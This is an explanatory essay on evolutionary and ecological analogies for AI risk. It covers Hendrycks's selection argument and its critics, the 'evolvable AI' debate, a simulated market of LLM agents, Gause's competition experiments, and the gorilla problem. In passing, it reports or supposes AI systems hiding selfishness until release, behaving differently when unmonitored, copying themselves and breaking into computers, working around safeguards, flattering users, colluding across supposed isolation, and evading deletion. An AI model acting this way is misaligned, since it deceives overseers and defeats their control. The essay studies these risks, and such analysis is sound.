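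They also think natural selection comes in degrees, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit from a few parents and change in small steps. But AI developers borrow ideas from their competitors, redesign whole systems at once, and can partly predict what a change will do. This makes AI development less like the evolution of lions and more like that of aircraft, which engineers improve partly by trial and error and partly by applying their understanding of aerodynamics.

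A domesticated AI could still be dangerous. An army might select the systems that kill most effectively, much as some breeders selected dogs for fighting. Humans would completely control how these systems reproduced and would get exactly the traits they selected for.

A harder problem is that an AI, unlike a dog, may understand what its breeders are looking for. If it were already somewhat selfish, it could hide this until people had released it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness the argument was meant to explain. They add that a truly Darwinian version of the argument would need AIs to become gradually more deceptive over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it.

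The first half of this reply is weak because selection does not have to create a trait that variation already supplies. If a few models misbehave only when they detect no monitoring, and developers discard the models they catch misbehaving, those few will survive alongside the honest ones. The second half, a request for evidence that designers would keep missing the problem, is better.

Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing time and money, the result could be as bad as Hendrycks fears. They do not think such feral systems would necessarily evolve blindly, because intelligent AIs might plan their own development. This is not very reassuring, since an AI's plans for its successors could leave people out entirely.

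### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen made a related complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had offered only verbal arguments. Cowen wanted a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics both use many of them, and he named two assumptions it should include.

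One objection was that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and most employers don't want ruthless assistants. This is domestication again, with customers as the breeders. Hendrycks's paper partly answers this objection by pointing out that people can reward an AI for seeming useful. For instance, if users prefer answers that agree with them, developers will end up with AIs that flatter users.

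Cowen also wanted the model to allow for contracts. An employer who can't watch a worker can pay for results instead. In the standard theory, this works perfectly if the worker doesn't mind risk. A risk-averse worker will want some guaranteed pay and will shirk a little, but still do a fair amount of work. Cowen argued that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and the shirkers would die out.

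Both assumptions are reasonable for systems that depend on human customers. The assumption about contracts is weaker, because the employer must be able to judge the result and the AI must want something the employer can withhold. But Cowen's basic criticism holds, because without a model or measurements nobody can estimate how strong the pressure towards selfishness is or how much pressure from customers would cancel it. A figure like 80% requires both estimates.

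### "Evolvable AI"

The argument gained support from biologists in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a well-known evolutionary theorist. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry is a professor, the three researchers warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge.

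They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. This is close to the difference between domesticated and feral AI. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that they accept that catastrophe is less likely as long as breeders stay in charge.

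Their concern doesn't depend on AI matching human intelligence, since viruses have killed enormous numbers of people without having any intelligence. Evolvable AI might also improve faster than most organisms can. Bacteria sometimes become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes from very different bacteria, and a language model might similarly identify abilities it lacks, then find and add the necessary code. Boudry and Friederich think such borrowing makes AI evolution less Darwinian. That may be correct as a classification, but it doesn't make the AI less dangerous, just as an infection is no easier to treat when the bacteria borrowed their resistance.

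The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* raises the possibility of a new major transition in evolution. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the term "major transition" in 1995 for changes in how living things store and pass on information. In many of these transitions, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, things that had reproduced independently could then reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Complex cells, for example, probably began as a union of two simpler organisms.

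Other biologists have used the same idea to make a very different forecast. In *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Rainey and Hochberg speculate that humans and AI might merge into a single evolutionary unit, in which humans provide energy and reproduction and AI handles information. They also warn that AI could evolve in ways people can't control. The theory of major evolutionary transitions allows for both outcomes and doesn't indicate which is more likely.

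In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026), Boudry welcomed the paper because he thinks people who worry about AI have paid too little attention to evolution, but he argued that the ecosystem scenario is further away than the paper suggests. Many of the paper's examples come from ordinary AI development, where engineers generate variants of a model or its instructions and keep the best. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls this domesticated evolution, because humans set the tests and control reproduction at every stage.

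Boudry later sent PNAS a shorter version of his criticism, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and others in which models broke into computers and made unauthorised copies of themselves there. They concede that these abilities did not evolve, but say that they make the ecosystem scenario possible.

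This makes ferality look less remote than it did when Boudry and Friederich first wrote. Even so, a system that can copy itself in an experiment is some way from a population that does so for many generations, with inherited differences, while people try to delete it. Boudry also doubts that AIs have the motive, and his short answer to the title question of *What Does AI Want?* is "nothing much". Blind selection doesn't require a motive, though. A computer virus has none, but it would evolve if its copies varied and some spread better than others.

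Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst that experts consider possible. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration in support, but their position goes further. The declaration says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures", which still requires weighing a measure's cost against the risk it removes.

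### Breeders get what they select for

Even if AI never becomes feral, people would still face the same problem as breeders, who get not only the traits they select for but also any traits linked to them. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs selected for flat faces and also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

An October 2026 experiment shows how this could happen with AI. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. The agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Those whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market.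 To replace them, the researchers picked prompts from the five most profitable agents and had the model rewrite them with random variations.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. An agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote. They initially used about 310 tokens per answer, so a typical agent lost about 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37% to 10%.

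The second market had no rule about accuracy, but accuracy still covaried with success, in the terms of the Price equation. Accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so prompts that led to short answers also led to wrong ones. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82.

The agents could not have been exploiting the rules, because they had no memory, received no feedback and had no information that they could go bankrupt. When the researchers instead removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs this change was not statistically significant. So the rewriting itself doesn't explain the collapse, and if anything it raised accuracy.

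Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits they already knew to be linked, and their market was much cruder than a real one. Real customers would notice if nine out of ten answers were wrong, and would switch to a competitor. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how customers would treat an obvious fault. It is better evidence about faults that customers can't see or don't think to check, when those faults are linked to something they are paying for.

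Domestication is harder when an AI's usefulness is linked to being difficult to control. An AI agent that continues working despite obstacles is more useful than one that often stops to ask. If the same persistence leads it to work around a safeguard, customers who choose the more useful agent will also choose the less controllable one. Müller and colleagues believe that this trade-off exists and makes breeding riskier. It is not yet clear how strong the trade-off is, and a developer who could separate the two traits would largely solve the problem.

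Müller and colleagues also point out that testers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, as a breeder judges a dog, and so may miss rare disasters. For example, if an AI fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, they should expect about one such failure a day.

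Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for the selection breeders carry out without meaning to, and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Much of the AI market seems to fit this category, because people decide which systems to copy but may not know everything they are choosing. Hendrycks's example of an AI too deeply embedded to switch off also fits, because the firm's managers have full control over whether it is copied and still keep the wrong system.

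Boudry and Friederich recognise that competition between companies can produce a result none of them intended, but they deny that it has to favour dangerous traits. They compare AI with other risky technologies such as aviation. Airlines compete hard, and an unsafe aircraft is bad for business. But a crash is public, and it is usually clear which aircraft crashed. An AI that misleads its users in ways they never discover is much less likely to hurt its developer's business.

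### Limit the copying or improve the criteria?

Both sides agree that AIs should not copy themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich say humans must always control AI reproduction, and the PNAS paper proposes restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material. This conflicts with Barnett's proposal to let capable AIs work for themselves and keep what they earn. An AI that could spend its income on computers to run more copies of itself would be feral by the biologists' test, even if it obeyed every other law.

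Partial control might also make the remaining AIs harder to catch. Boudry points out in Quillette that the copies best at evading destruction are the ones that multiply, as with bacteria that resist antibiotics. If 1,000 escaped AIs doubled in number each day and inspectors then deleted 60% of them, the population would shrink by a fifth daily, and only one or two would be left after a month. But a single variant that the inspectors caught only 40% of the time would have about 240 descendants by then. This is a good reason to prevent escapes, since cleaning up afterwards would select for evasion.

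Restrictions on copying need a defined threshold for when they apply. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to the PNAS paper, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't do much with the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model, not just the model. The wider scope makes sense because the agents in the simulated market evolved even though their underlying model never changed.

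The sides differ more over competition. If selection pressure is the danger, reducing it helps, and Hendrycks mentions economic and global coordination as a way to do so. He also proposes designing training objectives more carefully, inspecting the inner workings of AI systems, and setting up institutions to restrain selfish AIs. He expects each safeguard to have gaps and hopes that several together will cover them.

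If Boudry and Friederich are right, competition can continue as long as it rewards the right things. For example, a law that made developers pay for the harm their systems caused would work like the 500-unit fine for a wrong answer. The same competition ruined accuracy in one simulated market and raised it to 94% in the other. But this approach works only for faults that somebody can detect and price. Tougher competition would make the problem of hidden faults worse, because any developer who spent money looking for them would fall behind those who didn't. Slowing competition would give developers more time to find such faults, but it would also delay whatever good the systems might do.

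## AI systems and humans as competitors in an ecosystem

Natural selection might make AIs more selfish, as Hendrycks expects, but that doesn't determine whether people could live alongside them. Ecologists' best-known principle about coexistence is competitive exclusion: two species limited by the same resource cannot stably coexist. If humans and autonomous AIs are like two such species, one will eventually push out the other, even if they never fight.

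### Two species in a test tube

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Georgii Gause described experiments on two single-celled animals, *Paramecium aurelia* and the larger *Paramecium caudatum*. He kept them in small tubes of salt solution and fed them bacteria that could not multiply there, so he controlled how much food they had. Every day he replaced the liquid, added fresh bacteria, and removed a tenth of the animals to count them.

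Alone, each species grew until it was eating all the food. In one series, *P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64. When Gause put them together, they reached about 65 and 25 units by the fifth day, and there was no spare food. From then on, *P. aurelia* gradually displaced *P. caudatum* until none was left.

*P. aurelia* multiplied faster than *P. caudatum*, and neither species attacked the other. Each day, when Gause removed a tenth of both populations, *P. aurelia* replaced its own losses and also took some of the food that *P. caudatum* needed to recover. This small daily advantage was enough for *P. aurelia* to displace *P. caudatum*.

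The winner can depend on the conditions. In further experiments with two colleagues, Gause found that *P. caudatum* breeds faster without the bacterium he had used as food, because the bacterium's waste slowed it down. *P. aurelia* copes better with the waste.

*P. caudatum* can also survive beside a competitor that eats something else. In Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure about Gause's work, it dies out next to *P. aurelia*, which also eats mostly floating bacteria, but survives alongside *P. bursaria*, which eats mainly yeast. Ecologists say that species with different diets like these occupy different niches, and Gause thought this was why closely related species often live side by side in nature.

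This makes the principle hard to refute, because a biologist who finds two similar species living together can nearly always find some difference between them. Humans and AIs differ too, so anyone who uses the principle to forecast their future has to specify how much difference would let them coexist.

### How much overlap is too much?

The mathematicians Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka worked out equations that answer this for a simple case. *Graphical Analysis of Lotka-Volterra Competition Model*, a set of exercises in theoretical ecology, gives them in this form, with slightly different symbols:

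dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁) / K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when they have plenty of room. K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, the number of each that the environment could support without the other. The competition coefficient a₁₂ measures how much of species 1's room each member of species 2 takes up. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two members of species 2 take up as much room as one member of species 1. The coefficient a₂₁ measures the effect of species 1 on species 2.

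If species 2 lives alone and has reached K₂, a few arriving members of species 1 will find a₁₂K₂ of their room already taken. They can multiply only if a₁₂K₂ is less than K₁, or equivalently if a₁₂ is less than K₁/K₂. By the same reasoning, species 2 can recover from small numbers only if a₂₁ is less than K₂/K₁. If both conditions hold, the species coexist. If only one holds, the species that can recover from small numbers wins. If neither holds, the species with a large enough lead at the start wins.

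In this example, which uses invented numbers, humans are species 1 and AIs are species 2. The environment could support 100 humans (K₁ = 100) or 1,000 AIs (K₂ = 1,000), and each human takes up half as much room as an AI (a₂₁ = 0.5). The AIs survive because 0.5 is far below K₂/K₁, which is 10. Humans survive only if a₁₂, the room each AI takes up as a fraction of a human's, is below K₁/K₂, which is 0.1.

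| a₁₂ | Human room that 1,000 AIs take up | Humans in the end | AIs in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.09 | 90 | 10 | 995 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 51 | 974 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 90 | 955 |

If both survive, the number of humans is (K₁ − a₁₂K₂) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁). When a₁₂ is 0.05, this equals 50 / 0.975, or about 51.

Every row starts with the same number of equally capable AIs, so only the overlap in resources determines whether humans survive. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in the conditions. They decided Gause's experiment because his two species ate exactly the same food, which put them on the boundary between the possible outcomes, and the daily removals then favoured the species that bred faster. If humans and AIs ever depended on exactly the same resource, AIs would have a similar advantage after every setback because they could be copied in minutes.

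Even a small overlap doesn't guarantee that humans survive if the number of AIs keeps growing. With a₁₂ at 0.05, humans keep about half of their original population when there is room for 1,000 AIs. If the AIs find a way to support 2,000, humans disappear, even though each AI takes no more from them than before.

### Which resources overlap?

*The Limits to AIs*, an essay Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, applies Gause's principle to AI. Bardi expects AIs to run on solar power because it is the most abundant source of energy on Earth. People need sunny land for crops and AIs would need it for solar panels, so people "risk being paneled out." In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole planet and nothing biological would survive.

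This overlap is tiny at present. Bardi puts the average sunlight at the best sites on Earth at 200 watts per square metre. If panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, a one-gigawatt data centre needs about 25 square kilometres of them, and the panels for about 60,000 such data centres would cover 1% of the world's land. If the number of data centres started at one and doubled every year, their panels would cover 1% of the land after 16 years and all of it after 23. Nobody has shown that such growth could continue for so long, but if it did, competition for land could go from negligible to severe in a few years.

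Bardi thinks people will probably be spared, and he compares their position to that of grass on a mountain. Trees usually outcompete grass by shading it, but they can't live above the treeline, so grass grows there without competition from them. Similarly, solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live. Bardi estimates that 30% to 40% of the world's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for humans. He also expects AIs to move mostly into space, where a panel gets about seven times as much sunlight as at the best sites on Earth.

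The treeline is a weak analogy because trees cannot live above it, while solar panels still work in cloudy places but produce less power. AIs that had used up the deserts could move on to the forests if the extra power justified the expense. Bardi accepts this, so his optimism depends on space becoming the cheaper option before the good land runs out. Even then, in his scenario, AIs have mined most of the remaining minerals, and the human population is smaller and may have to go back to farming. Ecologists would still call this coexistence, because the term requires only that neither population falls to zero.

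AIs need electricity more directly than any other resource. A power grid's supply is limited in the short run, so a new data centre competes with households and factories for it. People can build more power stations in the long run, and the competition then moves to the land, fuel and metals that these require.

Income works differently because it gives access to everything else. Ecologists have found that when several species depend on one scarce resource, the one that can survive on the least of it usually wins. Wages could work similarly, since an AI needs only hardware and electricity while a worker needs food and a home. People without wages could then be outbid for land, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, long before land itself became scarce. But people who owned the AIs would gain, so how much AIs compete with people for income depends mainly on who owns the AIs.

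### What the equations leave out

In Gause's experiments, whichever *Paramecium* ate fastest got the food. Property law gives people some protection from being crowded out in this way. An AI that could use a farmer's land more profitably than she does would still have to rent or buy it from her, and she could refuse. This protection lasts only as long as people own something and the courts still enforce the law.

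The equations also assume that each species can only harm the other, but trade could make humans better off by raising their carrying capacity. If AIs in the example above invented crops and machines that let the environment support 600 humans instead of 100, about 133 humans would survive even with a₁₂ at 0.5, more than the 100 there would be without AIs. Humans could therefore survive a heavy overlap if the AIs' inventions reached them quickly enough.

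AIs today belong to companies and do the work customers pay for. An AI that manages a farm is more like a combine harvester than a rival species, and if it crowds anyone out, the competitor is the farm's owner. The two-species model begins to fit only when autonomous AIs can keep what they acquire and use it to reproduce.

Finally, the equations treat the competition coefficients as constants, but people can plan to change them. Gause's yeast experiments show how much the coefficients can depend on conditions. His two kinds of yeast hindered each other by producing alcohol, which stopped their growth before the food ran out. Without oxygen, one kind hindered the other about three times as much as the other hindered itself, but with a little oxygen this fell to 1.25 times. Similarly, a government could reduce the overlap in the resources that humans and AIs use by requiring data centres to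 build their own power supply or by keeping them off farmland. But AIs might plan too, and a capable AI could secure the best land before anyone saw a reason to protect it.

### Mutualism, avoidance or indifference

Some optimists point out that powerful creatures with conflicting aims seldom wipe each other out, and usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. In mutualism, both sides benefit. Ethiopian wolves, for example, walk among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. Avoidance is how people deal with jellyfish, which they could probably eradicate but can much more easily avoid by swimming elsewhere. Indifference is how most people treat plankton. On this view, Nick Bostrom's fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl as a servant is a poor guide, because most encounters between species end less dramatically.

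The optimists add that greater intelligence would make cooperation and avoidance easier as well as extermination, so it gives no reason to expect a worse outcome. It might even lead to a better one, because AIs and humans can talk to each other. People don't hire ants to inspect narrow pipes partly because they can't explain the job to them.

Invasive species are a good test of this argument. Grey squirrels came to Britain from North America in the nineteenth century and have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales, with little fighting. Greys get more out of the food in broadleaved woods, and they carry a virus that kills reds but rarely harms greys. Reds survive on the Isle of Wight, where the sea keeps greys out. Avoidance works well when the weaker competitor has somewhere to go that the stronger one can't reach or doesn't want.

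Most species that people introduce to a new country do little damage, and many soon die out. The harmful ones tend to multiply quickly and thrive in many different conditions, and autonomous AI would probably have both traits.

Habitat loss is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose a company clears a forest of a thousand species to plant oil palms. It may dislike two or three of the species as pests and be indifferent to the rest, but nearly all of them lose their home. The optimists admit that indifference can be destructive, and mention rainforests themselves. But then they can't count indifference as a peaceful outcome, because it is a motive and not a result. Most of their examples also involve species that don't need the same things. People leave plankton alone partly because they don't want to live in the open ocean. The relevant cases are those in which one species greatly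 expanded its use of something another needed, and humanity's record in such cases is poor.

Their point about intelligence fails for a related reason. People began clearing forests faster because chainsaws and tractors let them use more land, not because they came to hate the animals. Greater capability raises the carrying capacity of whoever has it, and in the equations this can drive out a competitor even if the overlap stays the same.

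Mutualism gives better grounds for hope, but like the peaceful trade that Barnett expects, it lasts only while AI systems have no cheaper alternative to humans. An AI that wanted rare orchids, for example, might pay humans to search for them until robots could do it for less.

Benefiting from a competitor early on doesn't show that the benefit will last either. In the first days of Gause's experiments, *P. caudatum* grew faster with its rival than it did alone, probably because the tube held too many bacteria and the rival helped thin them out. Once food became scarce, the rival drove it to extinction. People now benefit from AIs while AIs use very little of what people need, which is weak evidence about what will happen if AIs use a lot of it.

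### Many AI systems and no single ruler

Other writers use ecology more loosely, to describe a world with many kinds of AI. Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, contrasts this "AI ecology perspective" with the more familiar worry about superintelligence, in which one or a few AI agents become far more capable than everyone else. He imagines many different systems around the world, some like agents and others like services or corporations. Together, or with people, they could outperform humans at important tasks without any one of them being in charge. As an example of how this could go wrong, he cites Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine minds displace humans from the economy although no superintelligence takes over.

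Dafoe thinks this perspective helps people notice structural risks, which come from how a whole system works and not from anyone's malice or carelessness. The combustion engine led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, but it is hard to blame any particular engineer or driver for these. Competition over AI could cause what Dafoe calls value erosion, by pushing companies and countries to give up whatever slows them down, including safety, privacy and equality.

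He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he says that when one group adopts something advantageous, all the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources. Here the competitors are groups of people, some with better AI than others. Their needs overlap almost completely, since they all need the same food, land and jobs. By Gause's principle, someone without AI might have more to fear from people who have it than from the AI itself, though people also share laws and governments that can soften the competition.

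Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services, with no need for a single general agent. A translation service might know an enormous amount about chemistry, law and history, but it would use this knowledge only to turn one text into another. His argument has four steps:

1. AI will gradually automate every task that people do, including the tasks involved in AI research.
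2. AI could therefore improve very quickly through many separate research tools, without any system rewriting itself.
3. These tools could develop any new service that people wanted, so together they would provide general intelligence.
4. People would then gain little from building a general agent that modifies itself, and such an agent would be riskier.

The fourth step has not been a good prediction, though it may be right as advice. Since 2019, developers have mostly trained large general models and adapted them to particular tasks, and they have put much effort into building agents. The distinction between knowledge and goals has held up better, because a general model can translate a contract without having any goals concerning the people who signed it.

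Drexler warns that AI services could help criminals, become addictive, or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. He also thinks a system can drift towards acquiring resources or preserving itself without anything like a will. He calls this a tropism, the biologist's word for the way a plant grows towards light.

Having many AI systems makes it harder for any one of them to seize control, but it does not reduce their total use of resources. *P. caudatum* lost its food in the tube without any single organism being in control. In the earlier example, humans would be no better off if the 974 AIs belonged to twenty specialised populations instead of one, as long as each AI took up the same amount of the room available to humans.

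### Watching the whole system

If the danger comes from the ecosystem, inspecting one AI's goals isn't enough to find it. Suppose a bookseller's program always charges 1% less than its only rival, while the rival's program always charges 27% more than the bookseller. Each rule might make sense for its owner, but together they raise the price by about 26% a round, so a $50 book costs more than $1 million after 44 rounds. Testing either program alone would not reveal the problem. Such effects have now been observed in practice. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and worked together during a test.

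Diversity among AI systems also matters more from this perspective. Drexler suggests having AI systems check each other's work, and argues that collusion between them is fragile and easy to disrupt. If three independent systems each miss 10% of dangerous plans, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if all three are versions of the same general model, they may miss the same plans, in which case the second and third checks would add almost nothing. Farmers who plant a single variety of potato face a similar risk, because one disease can destroy the whole crop. The move from specialised systems to a few general models has therefore weakened one of the main safeguards in Drexler's scheme.

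Someone would also have to track how much all the AIs take together, because that total determines whether people are crowded out. A single data centre may take a trivial amount of a country's land and power, and the official who approves it may be right to do so. No single developer can control the total, and a developer may not even know it. Regulators could track AI's share of electricity, land and paid work, as ecologists track the spread of a new species.

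Dafoe concludes that someone who mainly fears a superintelligence should concentrate on the few groups most likely to build one. From the ecology perspective, he argues, the risk may be just as high but is spread across many more situations, so experts on war, trade, competition law and politics have more to contribute. He compares this to cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy. He would fund work on both kinds of risk, but he admits that a broader view makes it harder to decide what to do first.

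Monitoring would do little good if nobody could act on the results. A legal limit on the land and power available to AI could protect people, much as the sea protects the Isle of Wight's red squirrels from grey squirrels. Governments would find it much easier to set this limit while AI companies were still well below it, because a company that had already exceeded it would have a strong reason to oppose it.

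## AI as a superior species, a servant, a child or a parent

A government that bars AI from using farmland treats it as a rival. Some writers instead compare AI to a servant, a child or a parent, or compare humans to gorillas in a world run by a more intelligent species. Each comparison presupposes who gives the orders and what each side owes the other.

| Role of AI | Who holds control | What the parties compete for | Who benefits |
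|---|---|---|---|
| Superior species | AI | Land, energy and a say over the future | AI, and humans if it allows them to |
| Servant or owned animal | The owner | Nothing, if the AI has no aims of its own | The owner |
| Grown child | Each party runs its own life | Jobs, wealth and influence, as generations do | Both, if the child turns out well |
| Parent | AI, for the humans' good | How much freedom the humans get | Humans |

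### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and that gorillas' future now depends on what humans allow. He asked whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines, and called this the "gorilla problem" in a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. In *AI Regulation*, his opening statement to a US Senate hearing, Russell (2023) asked more bluntly how people could keep power forever over things that will become more powerful than they are.

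The inference has four steps:

1. Humans decide what happens to gorillas.
2. They can do this because they are more intelligent.
3. Machines will become much more intelligent than humans.
4. Therefore machines will be able to decide what happens to humans, unless something prevents it.

Even if the argument is correct, its conclusion is only about control. Whether humans would be harmed or benefit would depend on the machines' goals. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than 1,000 because people protect them, while people have hunted other gorillas and cleared their forests.

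The second step is weaker than it looks. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in an interview reported by ThePrint, rejects the idea that intelligence is a magical substance that people have in varying quantities. The technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, and that this has not protected them. This is a good answer to Kelly, but it also shows that only some mental abilities bring control, so anyone making the argument needs to specify which ones.

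*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) suggests that humans' advantage over chimpanzees comes from language and from technology that each generation improves. No other animal has either, and early humans, whose brains were much like ours, had very little of the technology. Vinding thinks nobody can repeat the step from having neither to having both, so the gap between AI and humans will not be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees. People already understand physics, economics and game theory well enough to reason about minds far more capable than their own.

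This is a strong objection to the claim that advanced AI would be incomprehensible, but a weaker one to the claim that it could take control. If human power comes from accumulated knowledge, AI systems have access to most of it, since developers train them on what people have written. Vinding's own chess example also weakens the objection to the second claim, because it shows that a fairly small lead can decide nearly every contest. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the best human rating ever is 2882, and perfect play might reach about 3600, so human players span most of the range. But the best human would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against a perfect player rated about 700 points higher.

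In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls the argument from other species "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many places.

### Gorillas did not design humans

Carlsmith thinks another difference matters more. Gorillas and chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people choose an AI system's training data, test its behaviour and decide whether to release it. If this steering works, machines could be far more intelligent than people and still do what people want, so the fourth step would fail. We can't learn from the gorillas' history whether it will work, because they never had the chance to try it.

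Carlsmith himself is not very reassured. In 2022 he raised his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%. He finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning sobering. For example, people invented contraception even though evolution selected them for leaving descendants.

In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett repeats the AI researcher Quintin Pope's reply to the argument that human evolution shows a trained AI will behave differently after its release. Each person learns from birth in the surroundings they live in, so a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are the results of two separate training runs, rather than a single system trained in the Stone Age and then moved to a city. This is a good reason not to cite evolution as proof that an AI's behavior will change after release. But evolution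 is still an example of how a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another.

Designers might also lack the concepts they need. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants, meaning that they do what the ants want as the ants understand it. Ants could ask for more sugar and a dry nest, but they could not ask for a cure for a fungal disease because they have no concept of medicine. Conitzer worries that human concepts may be just as inadequate for guiding a far superior mind. Unlike ants, humans know their concepts are limited, so they could ask an AI to explain its plans and wait for permission, though this would help only if they could understand the explanation.

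*The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a flock of sparrows that brings danger on itself by seeking an owl to build nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, thinks they should learn to tame owls before they bring one home. The others reply that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, and most fly off to look for one. Two or three stay behind to work on taming, which proves very difficult without an owl to practise on.

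The fable fits AI better than the gorillas' history does, because the sparrows can choose whether to raise the owl. Its main point, that people should learn to control something dangerous before they build it, doesn't depend on owls being like machines. However, the sparrows had no part in forming the owl's instincts, while AI developers make the egg as well. One reader suggested that if all went well, AI would be born tame. Another pointed out that people often prepare for things they can't yet test, as Alan Turing did when he studied computation before computers existed.

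Developers today can practise on the AI systems they have already built, which removes part of Scronkfinkle's difficulty. But a method that works on these systems may fail on more capable ones, just as one that works on an owlet may fail on a grown owl that can fly away.

### The gorilla in the room

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) reverses the image by making AI the gorilla, the proverbial 800-pound animal that sits where it likes. It argues that lawmakers have fallen into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a product in one law and as a platform or infrastructure in another. It proposes instead to count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and private enterprises. The four compete for economic power, control of information, influence over public opinion, legitimate authority and physical force.

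A system counts as an actor if others treat its outputs as decisions, must arrange their behaviour around it, and can't easily bypass it. It doesn't have to be conscious. Companies can own property and go to court although nobody thinks they have minds of their own.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues then borrow from James Madison, who helped design the American constitution so that no one could gather all the power. Some of the measures they propose would spread power out. Communities could refuse an AI system after an assessment of its effects, public and open-source models would compete with private ones, and people could override AI in high-stakes decisions. An AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. Other measures would be centralised. Organisations that use AI would have a legal duty to act in the interest of the people it affects, and an independent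 body could demand evidence from them. The law would keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing and asylum, and governments would build their own AI infrastructure.

Most of these measures are sensible, but they don't depend on AI being an actor. A community could also veto a tool that a powerful company uses. One of the paper's examples doesn't meet the paper's own test. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled, and the algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments, which shows that it could override the algorithm quite easily.

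Thinking of an AI system as an actor is more useful when an organisation has come to depend on it. A welfare office that has rebuilt its procedures around an algorithm and retrained its staff may find the algorithm very hard to remove. A safety inspection before the sale would not reveal this dependence, but an expiry date would force the office to stay able to work without the algorithm.

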